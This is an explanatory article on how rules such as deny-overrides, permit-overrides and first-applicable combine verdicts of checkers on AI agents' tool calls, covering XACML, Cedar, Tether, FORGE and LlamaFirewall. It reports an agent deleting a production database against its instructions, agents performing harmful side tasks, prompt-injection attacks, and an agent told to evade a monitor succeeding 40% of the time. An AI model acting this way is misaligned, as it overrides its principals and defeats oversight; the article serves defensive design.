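# How to combine the verdicts of several safety checks on an AI agent's actions

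## What is combined: permits, denials, silence and errors

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or changing a database record, and ordinary software carries them out. Many systems check the chosen action before the software executes it. A checker is anything that judges the action at that point, such as a set of written rules, a classifier, a second language model, or a person. Its verdict is what it returns for one action. A system with several checkers also needs a combining rule, a procedure that turns their verdicts into one decision about whether to execute the action.

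By 2002, designers of corporate access-control systems were working on how to combine verdicts when several departments of one company had rules about the same files. The best-known combining rules got their names in that work. Every checker in those systems was a written rule. An AI agent's checkers are usually a mixture of written rules and other kinds of checker, and they differ in what information they have and how they go wrong.

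### Why one action has several checkers

Suppose a customer-support agent proposes to email a customer list to an address outside the company. The information needed to decide whether to allow this is in different places. Databases record whether the recipient is a business partner and whether anybody has approved the export. If the idea came from an instruction that an outsider planted in a support ticket, rather than from the user, that instruction is somewhere in the text the agent has read. The attachment needs to be checked for passwords. Only someone or something that reads the whole conversation can tell whether sending the list makes sense.

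*LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls against formal policies, distinguishes whether an action is well-formed from whether it is permitted. A well-formed refund may still be forbidden, because permission can depend on the state of the database, the agent's earlier actions, or whether someone authorized the step beforehand. A checker that receives only the text of the proposed call lacks this information.

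Several checks are also needed because different people write the requirements. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) surveys what practitioners mean by "policy" and finds that they use the word for privacy law, content standards, business rules, security controls, service requirements and model specifications. A company's application usually has to satisfy several of these at once, but most available tools handle only one type. The paper also makes the familiar security argument for defence in depth. Even a well-trained language model is a single layer of protection with gaps that no known method closes completely, so other layers are needed as well.

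Current systems reflect both reasons. LlamaFirewall, one of the frameworks that *guardscope* (2026) describes, combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its restrictions), a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, the layers are mostly rules. They include fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current run, rules from the user or the host application, and defaults for each tool. The layering is meant to stop a broad allow rule from overriding a restriction set for one task.

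An instruction in the agent's own prompt is not a checker in this sense. Baracaldo calls such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database even though its instructions clearly forbade any changes. The instruction may have made the deletion less likely, but nothing checked the model's action before it ran.

### Written policies, classifiers and model reviewers

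A written policy states who may do what, to which data and under which conditions, in a form that a machine can evaluate. Given the same request and the same records, it returns the same verdict every time, and anyone can look up why. But it covers only what its author foresaw. A rule that lets support agents email partner companies doesn't check whether a particular email is unusual. A policy also depends on other components. *Access Control Policy Combining* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2009) lists what can go wrong during evaluation: the service that supplies information about the user may be down, the rule may contain a mistake such as a division by zero, or the request may lack a field that the rule needs. These failures tend to be visible, because the software that evaluates the rule reports an error.

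A classifier takes text and returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1. One common type looks for prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in material that the agent reads. Classifiers can cover requirements that nobody knows how to write down exactly. Baracaldo contrasts a list of forbidden words, which a simple program can enforce, with a ban on hateful speech, which needs a trained model. But a wrong score raises no error message, so it looks just like a right one. The score also may not reflect what matters about an action. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a content classifier, judging a command that deletes an entire file system. Its verdict varies with the text around the command, although the important fact is that the deletion can't be undone.

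A model reviewer is a second language model that receives the proposed action, usually with a lot of context, and gives a judgement with reasons. The verifier in *PolicyGuide* (2026) receives the original policy text, the tool specifications, a graph of the permitted workflow, the interaction history and a record of what the customer has asked for. This is far more than a classifier normally gets, and the agent can use the reviewer's reasons to correct its plan. The reviewer can still misread the policy or invent things. *PolicyGuide*'s runtime therefore rejects any nonexistent workflow step that the verifier names, and it filters the verifier's authorizations against a fixed list of tools that can change data. A reviewer also reads much of the same text as the agent, including planted instructions.

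These differences are a reason to use different kinds of checker together. *Think Before You Act* (2026), for instance, combines a model whose output probability must pass a threshold with executable checks of plain facts about the state of the tools. People also serve as checkers, typically for the few actions that the automatic checkers refer to them.

### XACML: who decides and who enforces

Most of the vocabulary for combining verdicts comes from XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, a standard of the industry consortium OASIS. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002) is the committee specification of the first version. An early OASIS draft already had an appendix on "combining algorithms" that defined deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable. Version 3.0 became an OASIS standard in January 2013, and the ITU (2013), the United Nations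 agency for telecommunications, adopted an equivalent text. The newest version, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), is a draft from February 2026. It keeps the general model but no longer requires policies to be written in the markup format XML. XACML 4.0, defined in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), is now one of several notations for ACAL.

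The draft explains why combination is necessary. In a large company, the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments may each manage part of the security policy. Where personal data is at stake, the person the data concerns may set some of the terms of disclosure, and the company that holds the data may set others. Both sets of terms apply to the same request, so someone has to specify how to combine them. In XACML, the author of a policy does this by naming a combining algorithm in the policy.

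XACML's architecture separates deciding from enforcing. For the customer-list email, it would work like this:

1. The policy enforcement point, a piece of software in front of the mail tool, intercepts the agent's call and asks for a decision.
2. The policy decision point collects the rules that bear on the request.
3. If the rules need facts that the request does not contain, such as whether the recipient is a partner, the decision point gets them from a policy information point, typically a database or directory.
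4. The decision point evaluates the rules, combines their results and returns one outcome.
5. The enforcement point sends the email or blocks it.

Baracaldo recommends the same separation for agents. Developers would place hooks, fixed points where the program hands over control, at tool calls and other sensitive spots, and attach whatever checkers they need. They could then change a policy without touching the application, and the agent could reach the tool only through the hook. The combining rule belongs to the decision point, but the enforcement point must still select what to do when the result is neither permit nor deny.

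### The four outcomes and the default decision

In XACML, a checker can return one of four outcomes: permit, deny, not applicable or indeterminate. Not applicable means that the checker does not cover the action. Indeterminate means that the checker should have returned a verdict but could not, because of an error, a timeout or missing information.

In ACAL, a rule consists of a condition and an effect, which is either permit or deny. The rule returns its effect if the condition is true and "not applicable" if it is false. If the decision point cannot establish whether the condition is true or false, the result is indeterminate, and ACAL also keeps track of which verdict the rule could have given.

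A permit rule never denies anything. OASIS illustrates this with a rule at a fictional medical company that lets anyone with a company email address do anything. Bart Simpson, whose email address is from elsewhere, asks to read his own medical record. The rule's condition is false and there is no other rule, so the result is "not applicable" and his request has not yet been denied.

When no checker gives a verdict, the default decision determines what happens to Bart. Li and colleagues describe three types of enforcement point in XACML, all of which carry out a permit or a deny as given. When the outcome is not applicable or indeterminate, a deny-based enforcement point blocks the request, a permit-based one allows it, and the standard leaves the base type's behaviour undefined. Under the same policy, Bart therefore gets his record from a permit-based enforcement point but not from a deny-based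 one.

Agent systems do not always use these four outcomes. *Agentao*'s permission function, for example, returns allow, deny or prompt, where prompt means asking a person. Classifiers and model reviewers do not naturally produce any of the four, so someone has to write a rule that translates their output. For a classifier, the rule is normally to deny if the score is at or above a threshold and permit if it is below. The translation loses information, because with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.02 and 0.49 both become permits.

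### False blocks and missed harms

The final decision can be wrong in two ways. It can stop a harmless action (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a missed harm). The same terms apply to a single checker's verdict. If the checker is a classifier, lowering its threshold for denying an action reduces missed harms but increases false blocks.

False blocks can do serious harm. Baracaldo describes an application with one policy that forbids the agent to send email and another that requires it to message an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. If the prohibition takes precedence, the message is blocked and the user may die. Baracaldo considers it an open problem to resolve such conflicts in a way that fits the policies' intended purposes.

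Blocking the email with the customer list would be a false block if the recipient is a partner that handles the company's mailings and a manager approved the export last week in a system that the checkers don't read. This would cause some delay and annoyance. Allowing the email would be a missed harm if a support ticket contained a planted instruction and an attacker controls the recipient's mailbox at the partner company. Nobody could undo the disclosure. The checkers have to return their verdicts even though their inputs don't establish which case is true.

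### Five verdicts on one email

Here is what they return, in the order in which the system consults them:

1. A partner-email rule permits, because the recipient's address belongs to a company on the partner list.
2. An export rule denies any export of customer data unless the record shows an approval. The decision point cannot find the approval field, so the verdict is indeterminate.
3. A prompt-injection classifier gives the conversation a score of 0.35. Its threshold is 0.5, so it permits.
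4. A model reviewer denies, on the ground that nothing in the support request calls for the full customer list.
5. A credential scanner covers source code and configuration files. The attachment is a spreadsheet, so the scanner is not applicable.

Deny-overrides blocks the action if any checker denies it, and permit-overrides allows the action if any checker permits it. First-applicable goes through the checkers in a fixed order and takes the first verdict other than "not applicable". A simple majority of votes cast, which Li and colleagues call weak majority, compares the number of permits and denials and ignores all other verdicts.

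| Combining rule | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | The model reviewer's deny | Block |
| Permit-overrides | The partner-email rule's permit (the classifier's would do as well) | Allow |
| First-applicable, in the order above | The partner-email rule's permit | Allow |
| First-applicable, in reverse order | The model reviewer's deny, after the scanner drops out | Block |
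| Simple majority of votes cast | Two permits against one deny | Allow |

The checkers, their verdicts and the email are the same in every row. The split does not depend on the missing approval field or the inapplicable scanner, since removing both would leave all five decisions unchanged. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a documentation page from a vendor of authorization software, shows a similar split with only three rules, one that permits, one that denies and one that is not applicable.

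Small changes to the case affect the rows differently. Without the model reviewer there would be no deny, and the result under deny-overrides would depend on how the export rule's indeterminate result is counted. If the decision point had found the approval field but it was empty, the export rule would have denied, and the vote would be tied two to two. Permit-overrides would allow the email in both variants.

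The classifier's permit is also somewhat doubtful. A score of 0.35 means, at most, that the conversation does not look much like a prompt injection, not that anyone authorized the export. A designer could reasonably have translated low scores into "not applicable" instead, on the view that finding no injection is not a reason to permit the action. Four of the five decisions would stay the same, but the majority would become a one-to-one tie.

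## Deny-overrides: one refusal blocks the action

Deny-overrides blocks the email with the customer list because the model reviewer denied it, and ten more permits would have made no difference. The rule has three steps:

1. If any checker denies the action, block it.
2. Otherwise, if at least one checker permits it, allow it.
3. If no checker does either, apply the default decision.

Deny-overrides ignores any checker that returns "not applicable", and indeterminate verdicts need a separate convention. Deny-overrides is the k-of-n voting rule with k set to 1.

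### Restrictions that nobody can undo by accident

One argument for deny-overrides is that adding a checker can't unblock an action that the existing checkers denied. The rule's first step is to block the action if any verdict is a deny, and a new checker leaves the existing verdicts in place. The order of the checkers doesn't affect this step either, whereas under first-applicable it decides what happens to the email.

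Deny-overrides is most useful when the people who write the rules rarely talk to each other. Suppose the legal department forbids exports of customer data, and a year later a support manager who has never seen that rule writes a broad permission to email partner companies. Under permit-overrides, the new permission would let the agent email customer data to partners. Under deny-overrides, the export stays blocked, and neither side has to consult the other or work out where the new rule belongs in a list.

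The guarantee covers only explicit denials. If only the default was blocking an action, a new permission for that action allows it. A team that adds a permission therefore still has to check which actions the existing prohibitions don't cover.

### Cedar: default deny, forbid wins, no ordering

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has deny-overrides built in. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* sums up the design in three principles and illustrates them with a photo-sharing site.

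The first is default deny. Jane has a policy that permits her friends to view the photos in her trips album. Alice can view them because she is a friend. John isn't a friend and no other policy permits his request, so Cedar denies it. The second principle, forbid wins, means that a matching prohibition overrides every permission. The site forbids anyone but the owner to access a photo tagged as private, and Jane has accidentally shared a private photo of a receipt with her friends. Alice's request to view it matches both policies, so Cedar denies it. Cedar's documentation calls John's case an implicit deny and Alice's an explicit deny. The third principle, no ordering, means that the engine reaches the same decision whatever order it evaluates the policies in. AWS has proved with automated reasoning that Cedar's authorizer has all three properties.

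A forbid policy in Cedar either denies a request or has no effect on it. An "unless" clause can narrow the prohibition, for example by exempting the owner of a private photo, but the owner still needs a separate permit policy to get access.

AWS also uses Cedar to control agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, and Cedar decides whether to allow each call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The sample policy permits the call if the username is John and the amount is below 500. Read literally, that denies a refund of exactly $500, which the stated requirement allows. AWS's proofs do not rule out this small error, because they concern how Cedar combines policies, not whether a policy matches what its author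 wanted.

### Tether: deny-overrides with proofs

Cedar judges each request separately, which makes it hard to write a rule about where data has been. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a deny-overrides engine for coding agents that records where data has been. In the paper's example, a company lets an agent upload a status report to an outside site but wants its server inventory to stay private. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second because the file now contains the inventory.

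Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, traces the system calls, and translates them into abstract actions such as "copy" or "upload". A copy passes the source file's sensitivity label on to the destination. If the policy allows every action in the command, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

A policy is a set of rules. A rule that matches an action returns allow or deny, and one that does not match returns nothing. Let D be the set of verdicts that the matching rules return for action a when the system is in state S. The decision is then:

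- deny, if D contains a deny;
- allow, if D = {allow};
- d₀, if D is empty, where d₀ is the default that the policy's author chose.

A policy can also include other policies, and here Tether uses some lattice theory. Sistla and colleagues order policies by permissiveness, so that Π₁ ⊑ Π₂ means that Π₂ allows everything Π₁ allows. Any two policies then have a meet, Π₁ ⊓ Π₂, which allows an action only if both allow it, and a join, Π₁ ⊔ Π₂, which allows an action if either does. The keyword "require" combines policies by meet and "grant" combines them by join. The full decision is

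Π(S, a) = local(S, a) ⊓ required₁(S, a) ⊓ required₂(S, a) ⊓ …

The local part follows the three cases above, except when no local rule matches. Tether then falls back on d₀ ⊔ granted₁ ⊔ granted₂ ⊔ …, so the local part allows the action if the default or any granted policy allows it. A grant's permission therefore counts only when no local rule matches, and it never overrides a requirement. If the company with the customer list made its partner-email policy a grant and its export policy a requirement, the partner-email policy could allow an email that no local rule covered, but the export policy could still block it.

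Tether applies each included policy's own default before it takes the meet, so a required policy always returns allow or deny and never "not applicable". The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested requires four others, one of which has only a single rule, about gaining administrator privileges, and defaults to allow. If the default had been deny, that policy would have blocked every file read and upload, because it has no rule for them.

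The engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties:

- Deny-overrides monotonicity: if a local rule denies an action, the policy still denies it after its author adds any number of further local rules.
- Non-bypassability of requirements: if a required policy denies an action, the whole policy denies it, whatever the local rules, the default and the grants are.
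- Order invariance: rearranging the local rules, the requirements or the grants changes no decision.
- State preservation under denial: a denied action leaves every label and privilege as it was.

The last property is that a refused action does not change the engine's memory. Deleting a file resets its label to the least restrictive one, so without this guarantee an agent might clear a sensitive file's label by attempting a deletion that the policy refuses.

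All four are theorems about abstract actions, and they hold for real commands only if Tether translates the commands into abstract actions correctly. In one test of the translation, Sistla and colleagues instructed an agent to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third, after they had closed gaps such as the handling of hard links (second names for the same file).

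### What Tether blocked in tests

The proofs don't cover how much harmless work a policy stops. Sistla and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks. In both, coding agents carry out ordinary tasks, and in some runs they also carry out a harmful side task. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks and four harmful side tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks and 81 harmful side tasks. For comparison, they ran Auto Mode, the language-model reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy pasted into its instructions.

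| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
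| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

The 100% covers only runs that are in scope for Tether, meaning that every action runs in the foreground and belongs to a type that Tether can trace and model. No engine of this kind would detect an agent planting a malicious change in a file it is allowed to edit, because the change breaks no rule about data flow. Sistla and colleagues put the runs that require someone or something to read the content at 28.2% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can currently intercept only with a blanket ban. Banning all database connections would also stop honest work that needs a database. The paper doesn't make clear whether these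 percentages are shares of all the runs that could be replayed or only of those outside the main test.

The false-block rates are probably somewhat too low, too. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy against traces from the benchmarks until it stopped over-blocking the harmless ones, and they set each task's list of permitted files and hosts from the task description. A team that applied the policy to unfamiliar work would probably see more false blocks at first. Even so, Auto Mode with the policy in its instructions blocked fewer harmless runs on LinuxArena than Tether did, but it missed two attacks.

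Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, often made while installing a package, and 7 came from contact with undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 as correct refusals that a later version could replace with questions to the user. The other 17 came from reads of files marked secret or sensitive. For instance, a search through a whole disk opens secret files along with everything else, and Tether cannot determine from system calls whether the agent used their contents.

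### The same rule in Datalog

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) implements deny-overrides in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Its system, FORGE, maintains a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Before an action runs, FORGE collects the relevant facts and derives everything that follows from them under the policy. It blocks action a if it derives Deny(a), allows it if it derives Allow(a) but not Deny(a), and otherwise applies a default that each deployment sets.

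One of their rules denies an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, whether directly or through any number of intermediate steps. Applied to the customer list, this rule would deny the email if the agent had already read an untrusted support ticket, even one with no planted instruction.

In Datalog, adding a rule can still undo a denial if the rule changes the facts on which the denial depends. Another of the paper's examples denies a protected call if there is no approval for it. If a second team adds a rule that treats a thumbs-up in a chat channel as approval, the denial disappears, although nobody changed the prohibition. An extra rule that only concludes Allow(a) cannot have this effect. AgentCore avoids the problem between policies because no Cedar policy there refers to another, but someone can still switch off a forbid policy by changing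 the data it relies on.

### A default of deny or a default of allow

Deny-overrides doesn't specify what happens when no checker gives a verdict. Cedar always denies the action, while Tether and FORGE let whoever configures them choose. Palumbo and colleagues tested both defaults on an agent with classified files and an email tool. One policy granted permissions based on security clearance and denied everything else, while the other applied the rule about untrusted input and sensitive data and allowed everything else. Both policies prevented the theft of a secret document in all five trials and let a legitimate email through in all five, so the experiment is too small to show which works better.

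If the default is allow, a forgotten prohibition lets a harm through, and possibly nobody will ever hear of it. Forgetting a permission when the default is deny causes a false block, which somebody will soon complain about. That favours deny for a refund tool, where a company can list what it wants to permit. Such a list is much harder to write for a coding agent that runs arbitrary shell commands, and all four policies that Tether's test policy requires default to allow.

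A default of allow also makes permits redundant, because an action that no checker denies goes ahead anyway. Permits matter under a default of deny, but classifiers can issue too many of them. If the prompt-injection classifier from the email example in the list returns a permit for every low score, nearly every action has at least one permit. Step 2 of the algorithm then allows the action, and the default of deny is almost never used. To prevent this, the system can count a low score as "not applicable" and reserve permits for checkers that can determine whether someone has authority for the action.

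### How false blocks add up

Every checker with a veto is another chance to stop harmless work. Let fᵢ be the probability that checker i denies a harmless action. The action goes through only if none of the checkers denies it. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability ∏(1 − fᵢ), so the false-block rate of the whole set is

1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ).

Five checkers that each deny 3% of harmless actions together block 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%, of those actions. Ten checkers block 26.3%. To keep the total at 3% with five checkers, each would have to deny only about 0.6%.

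Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't help much. If all five checkers wrongly blocked the same harmless actions, the total would be 3%, and if their errors never coincided, it would be 15%. The total can never fall below the worst checker's rate, however good the others are.

The rates above are per action. If a task needs ten actions and errors are also independent from one action to the next, only about 22% of harmless tasks finish without a false block. This figure is too low for most real systems, since a checker that accepted one calendar entry will probably accept the next. Attacks are also rare in ordinary use, so most blocks fall on harmless work, as Sistla and colleagues note about their own system. If one run in a thousand were harmful, Tether's overall false-block rate of 4.7% would mean about 47 blocked harmless runs for each harmful one.

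In return, a harmful action gets through only if every checker misses it. Meta runs a deny-overrides system, LlamaFirewall, in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a last layer of defence. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, its jailbreak detector, PromptGuard 2, is a lightweight classifier, and its goal check, AlignmentCheck, prompts a language model to audit the agent's reasoning. Either check can stop the agent, and the other cannot lift the block.

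*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the tool outputs of agents doing everyday office tasks. Without a monitor, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. PromptGuard 2 alone reduced this to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck alone to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. Using both also reduced task utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, from 47.7% to 42.7%. PromptGuard 2 alone causes only a minimal loss, so AlignmentCheck presumably accounts for most of the drop. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks on a separate, proprietary dataset and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases.

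Adding PromptGuard 2 to AlignmentCheck was thus worthwhile, since it removed about 40% of the remaining attacks with little lost work. But if the two monitors' misses had been independent, attack success would have dropped further, to about 1.2%, so they seem to miss some of the same attacks.

Other vetoes prevent far more harmless tasks from being completed. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a prompt-injection classifier cut attack success on 76 AgentDojo tasks to 7.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. A filter that chose the agent's tools from the task description before the agent started cut attack success to 6.5% without reducing the share of harmless tasks completed. *CT0* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a small sample. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out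 of 64, but completed harmless tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a different guard, 2 attacks succeeded and 22 harmless tasks were completed. Because these differences are so large, the quality of the individual checkers matters more than their number.

### When one checker is wrong about everything

The standard objection to deny-overrides is that a single faulty checker can stop all work. Suppose an update makes the model reviewer deny every email with an attachment. The company then can't email an attached invoice, even if every other check permits it, and the support team can't fix the reviewer because someone else owns it.

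Legitimate exceptions, such as the message to an emergency contact in Baracaldo's example, have the same problem. Departments can add restrictions, but not exceptions, without consulting one another. Only the owner of the email ban can change it to allow the message.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a checker with a veto should cover only a narrow set of actions. In Cedar, a policy's scope and conditions determine which requests it matches. An "unless" clause could exempt the emergency contact from the email ban, though another policy would still have to permit the message. Similarly, if the credential scanner in the email example is limited to source code and configuration files, a fault in it can disrupt work on those files but can't stop the agent from sending spreadsheets. This works only if the software that calls the scanner enforces the limit, since a broken scanner may well ignore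 limits it is supposed to apply to itself.

Palumbo and colleagues tested how much the scope of a prohibition matters by running two policies in the same engine on AgentDojo, with an agent that saw the user's request again after each batch of tool outputs. The broad policy forbade any consequential action once untrusted content had entered the agent's context. The narrow policy checked whether the user had asked for the effect of each action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. Attack success was 14.1% with no policy, 0.6% under the broad policy and 0.9% under the narrow one. But the agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks with no policy, 33.2% under the broad policy and 62.5% under the narrow one. Narrowing the prohibition recovered more than half of the lost tasks with almost no loss of security, though the remaining drop of 21 percentage points is still large.

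A false block also does less damage if the agent can recover from it. FORGE tells the agent why it denied an action, so the agent can try something else. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where airline and retail agents must follow long written policies, enforcement raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline agents and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail agents. Many of the denials were presumably correct and prevented mistakes that would have failed the task. However, an agent can't recover if a checker denies every action.

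The other reply is to test a checker before giving it a veto. A team can run the new checker alongside the old ones for a few weeks, log its verdicts without acting on them, and count the harmless actions it would have stopped. To show with 95% confidence that its false-block rate is below 0.6%, the limit for each checker in a set of five, the team needs about 500 representative harmless actions with no false blocks. Written rules can be partly tested without traffic. Palumbo and colleagues note that software can search a Datalog policy for contradictions between allow and deny rules and determine when the policy would block a sensitive action, although these analyses are not always complete for recursive policies.

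Neither reply covers a checker that passed its tests but breaks later, after a model update or a change in its input format. The team then has to notice the jump in denials, and someone needs the power to suspend the checker. That person can in effect override its denials, so a team that uses deny-overrides still has to decide who may override them and for which actions.

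## Permit-overrides and first-applicable: authority or order decides

Under permit-overrides, any checker that can return a permit can override a denial. The rule is the mirror image of deny-overrides:

1. If any checker permits the action, allow it.
2. Otherwise, if at least one checker denies it, block it.
3. If no checker does either, apply the default decision.

First-applicable goes through the checkers in order and follows the first permit or deny. In XACML, an indeterminate verdict also ends the search and makes the combined result indeterminate. If the system gets through all the checkers without a verdict, the default decision applies.

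### Related rules in XACML

Permit-overrides can return "not applicable" or "indeterminate", which leaves the enforcement point to decide what to do. XACML 3.0 has two rules that avoid this. Deny-unless-permit allows the action if any checker permits it and blocks it otherwise. An explicit deny therefore has the same effect as no verdict, so a rule prohibiting an action serves mainly as documentation. Permit-unless-deny blocks the action if any checker denies it and allows it otherwise, so a crashed checker can't stop an action. OASIS considers both rules particularly useful at the top level of a policy, where the decision point should always produce a definite result.

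Only-one-applicable doesn't settle conflicts. The decision point checks each policy's stated scope to see whether it covers the request. If exactly one policy does, its result stands. If two or more do, the result is indeterminate, even if all of them would have permitted the action. This makes sense when policies are meant to cover separate areas, such as one policy per national subsidiary, because an overlap is then a mistake that somebody should fix. An agent's actions rarely divide that way. Four of the five checkers apply to the email with the customer list, so only-one-applicable would return indeterminate for it, and probably for most other emails. OASIS dropped the rule from its 2024 draft of XACML 4.0.

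### Exceptions, emergencies and approvals

Most bans have exceptions, and the people who know about an exception often don't own the ban. In Baracaldo's example of the message to an emergency contact, only the owner of the email ban can make the exception under deny-overrides. Under permit-overrides, the team responsible for user safety can write a permission for this one kind of message, and the agent can then send it. Prohibitions added later can't cancel that permission, just as permissions added later can't cancel a prohibition under deny-overrides.

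Approval can override a ban in the same way. When a manager who is entitled to release customer data approves one export, a checker finds the approval and returns a permit, which overrides the general ban on exports for that email. Overrides are needed most in emergencies. A doctor from another ward may need to open an unconscious patient's record, although the hospital normally restricts records to the doctors treating the patient. Security engineers call this break-glass access, after the pane over a fire alarm, and a ban with no override would prevent it.

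Several products offer a form of the rule. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, part of the documentation for its Agent Governance Toolkit, recommends a setting called "allow overrides" for systems that deny everything by default and grant exceptions to particular agents or teams. In agentgateway, which routes network traffic for agents, a lower-level policy normally replaces a higher-level one of the same type, but an authorization rule from any level can grant access. Chainlink's *Policy Library*, written for blockchain transactions rather than agents, includes a "BypassPolicy" that approves a transaction immediately if all the addresses it checks are on a list.

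### Precedence by position

Some policies contain exceptions to exceptions. A company might want these rules for its agent's email:

1. Deny any email that contains health data.
2. Permit email to partner companies.
3. Deny all email to outside addresses.

The list does what the company wants when it is read from the top. Deny-overrides would block every email to a partner because of rule 3, and permit-overrides would let health data go to partners because of rule 2. The company could fix either result with "unless" clauses, but these get longer and harder to check with each exception. In an ordered list, anyone can see which rule takes precedence. The log is also simple, because each decision comes from a single rule.

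An ordered list is also quick to evaluate. Deny-overrides can stop at the first deny, but it must run every check before allowing an action, and most of an agent's actions are harmless. First-applicable can stop at the first permit as well. Suppose a list ends with a model reviewer that takes two seconds, and the written rules before it settle 90% of actions almost instantly. The average delay is then about 0.2 seconds, whereas under deny-overrides every allowed action would wait the full two seconds. The drawback is that the reviewer never checks the 90% of actions that the rules settle.

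The classic application of first-applicable is the firewall, which compares each packet of network traffic with a list of rules. According to *Misconfiguration Management* (2019), most firewalls resolve overlaps between rules by applying the first one that matches, which introduces new kinds of configuration error.

### Microsoft's four strategies

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (draft specification, May 2026) covers all three main rules in one system. Each policy rule has a name, a condition, an action and a numerical priority. The engine checks the rules from highest priority to lowest, and the first one whose condition matches decides. This is first-applicable, with the order set by priority numbers instead of position. If no rule matches, the engine consults any external policy engines, such as Cedar, in a fixed order, and then applies a default, which is to allow unless the policy's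 author changes it.

The engine can use any of four strategies to resolve conflicting policy decisions. In the tutorial's test case, a ban for the whole organization has priority 100 and an exception for a single agent has priority 50.

| Strategy | What settles it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | The organization's ban | Block |
| Allow overrides | The agent's exception | Allow |
| Priority first match (the default) | The ban's higher priority | Block |
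| Most specific wins | The exception's narrower scope | Allow |

Raising the exception's priority to 150 would change only the decision under priority first match.

Most-specific-wins ranks policies by scope and uses priority only to break ties. The draft's scopes, from most to least specific, are agent, organization (meaning a unit within one), tenant and global, although the tutorial lists only agent, tenant and global. The argument for this strategy is that the people closest to an agent know best what it needs and don't have to negotiate priority numbers with everyone else. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a similar approach in a working product, where a project's rule about a tool takes precedence over less specific rules. But a narrow scope is no evidence of authority, and anyone allowed to write a rule for one agent can lift a ban that the whole organization relies on.

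Priority numbers have a similar weakness. The tutorial loads policies from a global folder, a team folder and a folder of agent overrides into one list, and the rule with the highest number wins. A team can therefore override a global ban with priority 1000 by giving its own rule priority 1001. The draft's evaluation procedure also has no tie-break, even though every rule has priority 0 unless its author sets another value.

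### A development folder that tries to allow deletion

Different projects in one code repository may need different rules, so Microsoft's engine lets each folder have its own policy file. A folder also inherits the policies above it, because the engine merges the files from the root down to the folder where the action takes place. A rule in a lower (child) file can replace a rule in a higher (parent) file if it has the same name and its author has marked it as an override. It can never replace a deny. The draft works through an example with two files:

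- The root file contains a rule called "no-delete" with priority 200, which denies the deletion tool.
- The development folder's file contains a rule with the same name and priority 300, marked as an override, which allows the deletion tool.

Suppose the agent proposes a deletion in the development folder. The engine collects both files and finds two rules with the same name. Because the parent rule is a deny, the engine drops the child rule without comparing 300 with 200. Only the parent rule is left, so the deletion stays blocked.

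Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), the record of this design decision, explains that without the protection, a team could neutralize an organization-wide ban with a rule in its own file. A team with a legitimate need has to get the parent policy changed, and Microsoft accepts this loss of flexibility.

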